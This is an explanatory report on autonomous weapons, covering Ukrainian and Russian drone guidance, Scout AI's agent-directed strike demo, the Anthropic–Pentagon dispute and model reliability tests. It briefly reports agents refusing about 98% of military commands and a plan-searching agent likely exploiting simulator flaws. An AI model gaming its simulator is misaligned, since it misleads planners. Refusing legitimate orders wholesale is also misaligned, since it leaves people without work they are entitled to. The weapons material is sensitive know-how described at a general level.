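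Combat data can correct a simulator's numbers more easily than its underlying theory. Strike records tend to overrepresent successful strikes, because a drone that loses its video link early leaves little to record. They also describe only one war, against an enemy who keeps changing. The United States has no combat data on a naval war with China, the scenario Indo-Pacific Command most wants its simulators for.

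Planners can use a simulator to compare options without trusting its predictions. Suppose a simulator gives one convoy route a 70% chance of success and another 60%, when the true figures are 55% and 45%. Both predictions are 15 points too high, but the ranking is correct. This works when the error affects both options about equally, as it might with two routes through the same country. The comparison fails if one plan depends on radio-controlled drones, the other on artillery, and the simulator leaves out jamming, because the simulator will overestimate only the first plan's chances.

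Running the simulator more often reduces the uncertainty from chance, but not the error in the model itself. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, points out that designers can now run a scenario thousands of times before people play it and see the whole range of outcomes. If a plan succeeds in half of 1,000 runs, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way, and 100,000 runs would cut this to about 0.3.

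Searching for the best plan can make that error worse. Imagine 1,000 plans that would each succeed 50% of the time in reality, and a simulator whose error on each plan is independent and typically about five percentage points. The best-looking plan would score about 66% in the simulator on average, and its whole apparent advantage would be error. An agent that searches more plans than a human staff could is therefore more likely to recommend one that exploits a flaw in the simulator. Planners can guard against this by testing the winning plan in a second simulator, built by different people on different assumptions. This is close to the idea behind TIAMAT.

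Simulators are probably most trustworthy when a plan fails in them for a reason that people can check. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, Chretien (2026), a retired US Army simulation officer, describes turning his board game about military supply into a program with AI help and running it 1,000 times to look for hidden friction. If a plan keeps failing in such a game because the fuel runs out on the third day, a logistics officer can check the fuel figures without trusting anything else in the game. Matlin similarly recommends putting language-model agents into wargames as stress tests to see how they fail.

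## Which autonomous functions are in combat use today?

As far as the public record shows, no army has used a game-trained agent in battle. But weapons have carried out parts of an attack by themselves since 1943, when German and American torpedoes began steering toward the sound of a ship's propellers. Software used in combat now performs tasks ranging from correcting a gun's aim to choosing targets, though there is much better evidence that it corrects aim than that it chooses targets.

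### Automatic weapons before machine learning

Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted its ships with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can run a whole engagement in automatic mode. Its radar detects an approaching object, and its computer uses the object's speed and course to assess whether it threatens the ship. If so, the gun fires and tracks its shells to correct the aim. The crew turns on the automatic mode and can stop the gun, but approving each shot would take too long because an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds.

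A land version went to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, and the Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, uses similar automation for attack. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Harpy detects radar transmissions and compares them with types stored in its memory, without using a neural network. Nobody approves the attack, so Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

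Autonomous ship defence and anti-radar weapons can identify their targets because those targets resemble almost nothing else. Very few objects fly toward a warship at 300 metres a second, and a military radar, unlike a tractor or bus, emits a distinctive pattern of pulses. The weapon has to distinguish only a handful of object types, and commanders can keep friendly aircraft out of the area while it is switched on. Real threats also make up a large share of the objects it examines, so it avoids most of the false alarms that occur when targets are rare.

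These weapons become less reliable when those conditions don't hold. In March 2003, a Patriot battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had little time to check. A British inquiry listed the broad classification rules among the causes, along with a probable fault in the jet's identification transponder. Both friendly aircraft and missiles were in the air that day, and speed and course were not enough to tell them apart.

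Automatic weapons that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attack are exempt from the senior-level review in the Pentagon's directive, provided that operators supervise them and they engage objects, not people.

### Steering the last stretch

The most common autonomous function in Ukraine is terminal guidance. The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using live video from its camera. Since at least mid-2023, Russia and Ukraine have both put increasing effort into drones that memorise a target's image and follow it, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group.

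CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, outlines how this works. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video feed and hands over control. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone toward it. The pilot can make small corrections while the radio link works, and the drone carries on if jamming or a hill cuts the signal.

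Besides losing the link, pilots contend with signal delays of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering at a place the truck has already left. Software on the drone avoids almost all of this delay.

Guidance software can follow a target without identifying it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study like Bondar's 2025 paper, describes the guidance on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone. Once the operator has locked on, the drone follows a moving shape that contrasts with its background, without classifying it as a tank or a van.

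Other products also propose targets. The module from the Ukrainian company ZIR picks out vehicles and infantry by itself, from about a kilometre away by the company's account, and the operator confirms the target. In Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator any more", October 2026), a soldier says the appeal is that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square when the operator may not even see it.

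The drone in that quotation is nominally semi-autonomous because a person still approves the attack, but a person who can't see the target can check little. AIN cites Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, who made this point about targeting software in 2025. The operator makes the final decision, but the software selects which possible targets the operator sees, and people tend to trust a machine's suggestions more than they should.

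### How much does terminal guidance help?

According to a widely quoted figure from a March 2025 CSIS paper, terminal guidance raises the success rate of small attack drones from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS also reports that units can now often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

The two findings are consistent because, if each drone succeeds with probability p, a hit takes 1/p drones on average. That is five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. The second finding therefore adds little independent support to the first. CSIS's summary that guided drones are "three to four times more likely to succeed" holds if the unguided rate is 20%, but a rise from 15% to 75% would be a fivefold gain.

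All of these figures come from interviews. CSIS says that interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, which is stronger evidence than one manufacturer's claims, but some of the interviewees sell the product. No published trial has compared similar crews attacking similar targets in the same weeks, with and without the software. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) repeats the 70–80% figure a year later, but it relies on the same interviews and so adds no independent evidence.

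Hit rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 40 to faults, jamming or enemy fire before the pilot finds a target. If the software guides 75% of the remaining 60 to the target, the unit gets 45 hits. The software's maker could correctly report a hit rate of 75%, and the unit's supply officer could correctly report 45%. CSIS does not say which kind of rate its interviewees meant.

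Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who served with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025, reported in War on the Rocks that, by his own count, the team's standard drones hit the intended target in 43% of sorties. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included requested missions that the team had to turn down for reasons such as weather or interference. His 43% is well above CSIS's baseline, but within the 30–50% that CSIS gives for highly skilled pilots without AI. For those pilots, a rise to 70–80% would multiply their hit rate by about 1.5 to 2.5.

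The software probably helps weak pilots most. That is still valuable to an army short of people, because CSIS found that soldiers could learn the automatic functions in a day or less. CSIS says the drone lands within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point, so a drone aimed at a tank will probably hit it, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

The software almost certainly helps drones get around jamming, since armies on both sides keep buying it, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Ukraine and Russia also avoid jamming by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables, which add weight and limit range but require no AI.

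### From quadcopters to longer-range drones

Ukraine began using terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025, on short-range quadcopters, according to Axe (2026), *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. In 2026 it spread to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which fly much further. Axe reports that from the spring these drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

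The software is more useful at longer range. A drone flying low over a road 100 kilometres away is below the radio horizon, so its pilot tends to lose the video feed just as the attack begins. Relay aircraft or satellite links can help, but they cost money and may not be available.

By April 2026, according to Bondar, Russia had also made basic homing software, which only follows a contrasting shape, standard on every mass-produced version of the Molniya. This cheap software has seen more use than the expensive kind. Russian units reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya version in September 2025, against roughly 400 of the Lancet, a more sophisticated loitering munition that costs many times as much.

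Long-range drones may also be becoming more autonomous. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which has attacked oil refineries more than 1,000 kilometres away, flew parts of its route by itself while people mostly handled the final approach. Planners gave its operators a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. In October 2026, 24 Канал's *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів* ("They strike at 2,000 kilometres") quoted the aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap as saying that AI now helps such drones reach the exact target. One television commentator is weak evidence, and Ukrainian officials do not discuss the subject.

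Ukraine's Defence Ministry wants machine vision on every drone at the front, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) ("AI has begun to control drones on the battlefield"). More than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on AI drones by August 2026, and units could order 46 such products through the state's online marketplace. Terminal guidance toward targets that people have chosen is at stage 5 of the five-stage scale on both sides.

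Assessments of its effect on the course of the war differ. Axe thinks the fixed-wing version may prove decisive. An analyst at a London defence institute, quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, gives drones part of the credit for Ukraine's improved position but "much more" to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery. Both could be right if the drones reduce Russian supplies and ordinary soldiers exploit the shortages.

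### Weapons that look for their own targets

The strongest case for a fielded weapon that both searches for and chooses its targets is Russia's V2U, a small winged attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart recovered V2Us. Those from June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, according to Bondar, so an operator could have stayed in contact. Those from October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have approved an attack or called one off after launch.

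The drone has no modem, and its software reportedly includes a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely used and freely available object detector. A drone that carries a detector but can't send the results to anyone is presumably acting on them itself. The missing modem alone wouldn't prove that it chooses targets, since a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that level of confidence seems right.

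Bondar's best-known example is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after coming across vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as group decision-making by the drones, but V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so a person might have redirected the group. She also suggests, as an inference, that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, which would let them coordinate without radio.

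Nobody outside Russia knows how many V2Us its forces have launched, what share hit anything, or what they trained the detector to look for. Bondar writes that the detector relies on contrast, shape and motion and does not classify objects. That is puzzling, because detectors of this family normally assign every object to a class. Bondar's account leaves open whether a V2U can tell an army truck from a delivery van. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist cited in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, says that Russia's self-targeting drones do not distinguish military from civilian targets.

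The V2U can therefore be at stage 5 for searching, recognising and deciding while doing all three badly. The difficulty described earlier, of telling rare targets from everything else, limits a weapon only if its users care about hitting the wrong things.

The evidence for autonomous attacks in Ukraine is weaker. In June 2026 the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist about a trial near Bakhmut in which drones lost contact with their operators after entering a set area, then found and attacked targets themselves. InternetUA, which retold the story, reports that people later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. That part of the front was under constant fire, so other weapons may have caused these losses. The date is also unclear, because Kokhanovskyi put the trial about two years earlier, during Ukraine's counteroffensive, but the counteroffensive around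 Bakhmut took place in 2023. Holovne v Ukraini's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (2026) ("No operator and no link") presented the killings as fact in its headline but as a possibility in its text. Kokhanovskyi says the army has not widely adopted the technology.

In 2021, a UN panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that one had attacked a person by itself, though many headlines reported that one had.

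Manufacturers' claims have fared worse when someone checked them. The table sets four prominent claims beside what supports them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The V2U selects its own targets | Ukrainian specialists and Bondar | Recovered drones with a detector and no modem | No figures on launches, hits or mistakes |
| Ukrainian drones killed soldiers unaided in a trial | Their developer | Wrecks and bodies in the area | Nothing public ties them to the drones |
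| A large Russian drone, the Grom, will direct a swarm of ten smaller ones | Its maker, Kronshtadt | Exhibition models and statements since 2021 | No sign of use, and by 2025 the company was reportedly close to bankruptcy |
| The improved Lancet can hit fast-moving sea drones | Its maker, ZALA Aero | Video of a strike | Ukrainian specialists think a person steered it to the end |

On video, a drone steered by software can look much like one steered by a good pilot. In the Lancet case, the Ukrainian specialists judged from the shape of the flight path, so their conclusion is informed opinion, not proof.

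Reporting from autumn 2026 does not establish how common self-targeting has become. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS or a constant link") concluded that AI could navigate, recognise targets and correct a drone's course but could not yet fully replace the operator. Ten days later, 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) ("Autonomy without control") reported that people still played the decisive role, while Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned about losing control of military AI. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worried that battlefield incentives would eliminate human targeting, which implies that this had not yet happened.

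In late November, AIN and the Molfar institute cited Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. They explain that without satellite links or chains of relay aircraft, an army can strike deep behind the front only at places whose coordinates it already knows. A weapon that searches by itself could also attack moving trains or convoys.

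AIN argues that no technical obstacle remains, and that the number of cheap drones would outweigh even a 25% error rate. This shows that a crude self-targeting weapon is affordable, since an attacker can tolerate wasting one cheap drone in four. But some of the errors will be strikes on buses and ambulances, and the error rate may well exceed 25% when the detector works over unfamiliar ground.

### A position taken by robots

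In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. He said the Russians there surrendered and Ukraine lost no one. The Decoder reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. Most robot missions involve carrying supplies or evacuating the wounded, so the total is a poor measure of how often robots fight.

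Ukraine has not published how much of the assault people controlled remotely. The closest comparison is an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which dozens of ground robots and FPV drones cleared mines, fired machine guns and destroyed Russian positions with no infantry present. According to CSIS, people operated the robots remotely. In early 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to give ground vehicles autonomous navigation.

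Remote control is therefore by far the most likely explanation for the 2026 assault too, perhaps with terminal guidance on some of the drones. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study by the French institute Ifri published two months earlier, still described Ukraine's ground robots as experimental and noted their trouble with communications. The surrender also suggests remote control, because somebody had to see that the Russians were giving up and hold fire, and no fielded software is known to make that judgement.

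Ukraine's motive for using armed ground robots does not depend on autonomy. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that frontline units often have only 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold five to ten kilometres of front. A remotely driven robot with a machine gun keeps its operator out of the trench, but it doesn't save much labour.

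### Where the software came from

Almost all autonomous functions in combat use come from ordinary computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The American drone maker Skydio is the clearest example. CSIS reports that its tracking software began in 2014 as a way for consumer drones to film athletes. The company later retrained it to find military vehicles, and Ukrainian units now use its drones for reconnaissance. Russia's ZALA Aero seems to have followed a similar path. A Lancet drone operator called the AI that takes over in the final approach "Ira", and Bondar traced the name to IRRA, the company's software for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires from the air.

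Smaller developers build on freely available tools. ZIR trained its recognition software on open images and uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot. The V2U reportedly uses a public object detector. Developers then use combat footage to adapt these general tools to mud, camouflage and particular vehicles. CSIS found that developers prefer small models they can retrain quickly and run on cheap chips. Image-matching navigation dates back to the cruise missiles of the 1980s.

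The CSIS paper briefly mentions reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaStar and the dogfighting agents, twice. CSIS writes that some Ukrainian recognition systems use it alongside other techniques, and that it could help drones adapt to an enemy's tactics, but names no product that does either. The same passage describes what units actually had as "basic object recognition and tracking", so reinforcement learning can't have contributed much.

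The closest thing to a direct link between game-playing agents and fielded systems is Shield AI, an American defence firm that in 2021 bought Heron Systems, the developer of the winning dogfighting agent Falco. Three years later, Shield AI sent V-BAT reconnaissance drones running its Hivemind software to Ukraine. In one demonstration, a V-BAT got past seven jammers on a test range. In another, it flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and passed on the position for a rocket strike. According to CSIS, the part of Hivemind that made this possible combined data from cameras, motion sensors and satellite navigation to work out the aircraft's position. This is a long-established estimation problem, and Falco's skill at out-turning an opponent played no part in solving it.

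Games have probably contributed more by training people than by training AI. Russian volunteer schools teach drone pilots with a combat simulator called Kvadrosim, and youth programmes hold contests that imitate attacks by first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilots then choose the targets, and simple tracking software follows them.

Engineers developed today's autonomous weapons separately from game-playing agents, starting with a narrow job and the simplest software that could do it. Ukrainian drones and game-playing agents are therefore not at different points on a single path of development, with the agents ahead and waiting only for better hardware. Better game-playing agents would not have brought terminal guidance to the front any sooner, because following a truck was never the hard part of fielding it.

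Progress in games is a poor warning sign for autonomous weapons, because a weapon can become autonomous in a week without getting any better at identifying whom it is attacking. Russia seems to have removed operators' ability to supervise the V2U drone by leaving out a modem, with no breakthrough in AI. Terminal guidance with automatic target detection is similarly close to the legal threshold for an autonomous weapon, since a small software change could remove the need for an operator to confirm the target.

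## Have general-purpose agents been put in charge of weapons?

The tracking software on a Ukrainian attack drone does one narrow job, whereas a general-purpose agent would take an order in ordinary language and plan the whole mission, including which machine does what. In February 2026 Scout AI, a Californian start-up, released a video of such a system destroying a truck with an explosive drone. The demonstration is the clearest public case of a general-purpose model directing a weapon, but the company ran it on a closed site.

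### One truck in California

Scout AI calls its system Fury Orchestrator. According to TechSpot, a person entered a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) turned it into a plan. That model assigned tasks to smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on an off-road ground vehicle and the drones it carried. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones. They searched for the truck, one flew into it and exploded, and another kept watch and produced a report for the commander, according to NextGen Defense.

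Scout AI (2026) writes that a human stayed "in the loop for supervision", while TechSpot reports that nobody intervened in real time during the strike. Both can be true, because the commander approved the plan before the vehicle moved, and after that a person could watch but did not have to approve the attack. The approval came before any drone had found the truck, so it covered how to carry out the mission but could not cover whether the object in the camera image was the right one.

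Under the Pentagon's directive, Fury was a semi-autonomous weapon here if the commander picked out one particular truck, and an autonomous one if the order was to destroy any truck in an area, even though the software would be the same.

Scout AI says it used no scripted control or manual operation. But the target was an unarmed truck placed for the test, and the company's release doesn't give the size of the search area or the number of other vehicles in it. If the truck stood alone, recognising it was nearly as easy as recognising the enemy in a two-aircraft dogfight. The published accounts also mention no jamming, decoys or defenders.

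The release gives no success rate or number of attempts. If a system works one time in ten and its maker films ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one good video is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Nothing suggests that Scout AI chose its video this way, but a single success can't rule it out. On the five-stage scale, the demonstration reaches stage 3 for searching, recognising and engaging, because the drones used their own cameras under test conditions. The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development.

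Scout AI raised $100 million in April, when it had 34 staff and had booked $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year, according to Intelligence Community News. Its best-documented military work is on self-driving infantry vehicles and involves no weapon. Soldiers were due to evaluate the vehicles in May 2026, alongside those of two competitors, according to Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*. The Army wanted to assess how reliable commercial autonomy is, according to John, and the February video gave no reliability figure.

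### What the Pentagon is buying

Two of the seven priority projects in the Pentagon's January AI strategy bear directly on agents and weapons. The Department of War describes Swarm Forge as a competition that pairs elite units with technology companies to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The department's one-sentence description could cover both an agent that suggests targets to a staff officer and one that orders the attack.

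Swarm Forge runs field events called Crucibles. The Pentagon scheduled the second for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding in Florida and chose 25 of the 133 companies or teams that applied (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The 25 included Scout AI, Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin, as well as Shield AI, which owns the developer of the dogfighting agent Falco, and Helsing, whose agent flew a Gripen. Some were to demonstrate their systems and others only to observe, so selection is not evidence that a company's software worked.

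The most relevant contest, announced in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for many uncrewed vehicles from different makers. The contest's rounds get progressively harder, and companies that fail one drop out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to give orders in plain language, without clicking through menus. He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

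Several of the largest AI companies took part in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. People familiar with the arrangement said that OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in flying the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI also entered, although Musk had earlier argued against making new tools for killing people. Google won a place but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

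Scout AI is probably in the contest too. TechSpot reported that the company was competing for a contract for controlling several drones at once, and the full name of its product, Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, matches the contest's name.

OpenAI's limit does not clearly separate translating orders from targeting. Translating "move to the ridge and wait" takes little interpretation, but to translate "deal with the vehicles by the bridge," the software must decide which vehicles the commander meant and what "deal with" permits. A mistake in either decision becomes a targeting mistake, even if other software picks the aim point.

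In November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results only after the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, there is no public measure of how often any entrant's software carries out an order correctly.

### Why a large model plans and small software flies

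Fury has at least three layers. The large model plans, the smaller models on the vehicles interpret the scene and choose the next action, and each vehicle's existing controls keep it stable and moving. The planner reads a vehicle's technical documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle already accepts. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* explains that this lets the makers combine drones from different manufacturers without replacing the code that flies them. Keeping the flight controls separate from the decision-making also helped a policy trained on the F-16 to fly other fighters in simulation.

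Speed is the main reason for splitting the work. The table shows how far a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel between decisions if it made them at the same rate as each of four systems from earlier sections.

| System | Time per decision | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple shooting game | 3.2 seconds | 89 metres |
| Lumine 2, playing from the screen | 0.2 seconds | 5.6 metres |
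| The scene-reading part of the robot model GR00T N1 | 0.1 seconds | 2.8 metres |
| The Delft racing drone's control network | 0.002 seconds | 6 centimetres |

A drone that flew 89 metres before receiving each steering command would crash, but a planner can take three seconds to decide which of three drones should search the next field. The middle two systems are fast enough to choose a direction but too slow to stabilise a small quadcopter in a gust.

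Onboard computers further limit the choice of model. With each parameter compressed to half a byte, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up about 5 gigabytes and a 100-billion-parameter model about 50. To write each token (a word or part of one), a model of the simplest design has to read all its parameters from memory. If a computer small enough for a drone can read 100 gigabytes a second, the smaller model can write at most 20 tokens a second and the larger one at most two, provided it fits in memory. A 40-token instruction would then take at least 2 seconds with the smaller model and 20 with the larger. Many recent large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the computer still has to store all of them.

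These computers also use power that would otherwise keep the drone in the air, and one able to run even the 10-billion-parameter model could double the price of an attack drone that costs a few hundred dollars. According to the investor-research site Sacra, Scout AI's approach is to run the large model in a secure cloud or on an isolated computer at the site, and the smaller ones on the vehicles so that they can keep operating when the link fails. In that case, the smaller models have to tell one truck from another at the target without the most capable model.

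### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Eight days after Scout AI's release, a dispute about whether such models should control weapons reached a decisive point. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts prohibited their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted both limits removed.

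In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the safeguards needed to make up for the lack of trained soldiers' judgement did not yet exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

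Earlier the same day Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, had written on X that the department had no interest in AI weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", and gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. If Anthropic refused, the department would end a contract worth about $200 million and label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar firms that do business with the military from using its technology. The department also threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Emil Michael, who had helped launch the drone contest in January as acting head of the Defense Innovation Unit, called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex", according to Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon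 brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*.

On paper, the Pentagon and Anthropic agreed that people should stay involved. Nolan suggests that they may have defined "autonomous" differently, and the Scout AI demonstration shows how definitions could differ. A commander approved Fury's plan, so a human was involved, but nobody approved the attack itself. Amodei's definition might well cover a weapon used that way. US policy also allows autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews, so "all lawful purposes" includes them whatever the department currently intends. The two sides also disagreed about who decides. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to set limits on lawful operations, while Anthropic did not want to supply a product for a job it considered unsafe.

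The other companies' terms were looser, at least on paper. OpenAI and xAI had accepted contracts for all lawful purposes, and xAI had agreed to some classified work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he would seek the same limits as Anthropic in negotiations over classified use. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter backing Anthropic, and over 100 people at Google asked the company's chief scientist for similar restrictions.

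Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's limits, according to *AI JOE* (Knight, 2026), an article in WIRED. The American attacks on Iran began around the same time, and the article describes them as fuelled by AI. The Pentagon then blacklisted Claude while apparently still using it in that war, which puzzled the host of Science Friday. None of this is evidence that a general-purpose model controlled a weapon in Iran. AI reportedly helped identify targets there, and a person could have checked the results, but the military has disclosed too little for outsiders to know how carefully anyone did. General-purpose models have meanwhile become ordinary office tools at the Pentagon. Its GenAI.mil platform offers Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and OpenAI planned to add ChatGPT in July, according to Executive Gov.

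### How reliable are the best models?

A person close to Anthropic told Shah that the company was making a judgement about product safety. The person said that AI systems behave unpredictably in situations that are new to them, which in a weapon could cause friendly fire, a failed mission or unintended escalation. Tests of newer models since February are relevant to this factual claim.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a set, a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, and those five models passed 86% of the sets on average.

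Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores understate how well the models do on easy questions in general. The bar for "reliable" is also lower than it seems, because people working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is worse than the best models. Those people answered each question only once, so their consistency is unknown.

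For weapons, the type of error matters more than the error rate. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Partly hidden objects were involved in 16% of the cases where a model failed a question, and crews try to keep most military vehicles at least partly hidden. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

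Extra reasoning helps models little on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistent score dropped from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A slow planner in Fury's design can therefore make good use of its extra seconds, but a drone that hovers while its model reasons longer about a blurred shape gains little. The smallest models also did worst on images. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90% of the visual sets, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite passed 4%. Scout AI retrains its models for perception, which should help them with vehicles, but it has published no comparable scores.

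Small error rates compound across the steps of a mission, as they do across its functions. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time, and at 95% per step that falls to about 60%. A model that does very well on single questions can therefore perform poorly when operating a long mission.

Checking can recover much of the loss. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and a checker notices a fraction c of the failures, never rejects a success, and allows one more try. A step then succeeds with probability

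p + (1 − p)cp

If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the checker catches 90% of failures, one retry raises the success rate per step to 99.3%, and all ten steps succeed 93% of the time. If the checker catches only half of the failures, all ten succeed 77% of the time. Agents finish long computer tasks in roughly this way despite frequent mistakes, by running a program, reading the error message and fixing the code.

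The formula assumes that errors on the first and second tries are independent, but the exam results suggest they are not. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly with one try, and got at least one of four tries right on 97.9%. With independent errors, it would have failed all four tries only about once in four million questions. When the model misread a picture, it usually misread it again. Using another company's model as the checker would help only partly, because different models tend to miss the same questions. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

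General-purpose agents can also fail by refusing orders. Agents built on the best-known language models rejected about 98% of military commands in one paper cited by Defense One (2026). The same article quotes researchers who point out that, unlike a drone following waypoints, an agent can misinterpret an instruction, and that current oversight cannot detect this. Developers can train agents not to refuse, but they would then need to show that an agent still stops when an order no longer fits what its cameras show, which is much harder to test than obedience.

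On this evidence, Amodei's February claim was right about models in general, and later improvements have not overturned it. GPT-6 Astra passed 83% of the sets and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%, so the gap is closing fast. But the test used clean pictures and simple questions, and nobody was trying to fool the model. A defender of the Pentagon's position could fairly answer that soldiers make mistakes too, and that some missions need little recognition. At sea, far from shipping lanes, a model with 95% accuracy might be good enough. The right test would compare agents with crews on the same mission, but neither side of the dispute has published one. The dispute also covers only frontier models. Russia's V2U drone appears to choose its own targets with a small, freely available detector, and no contract with an AI company restricts its use.

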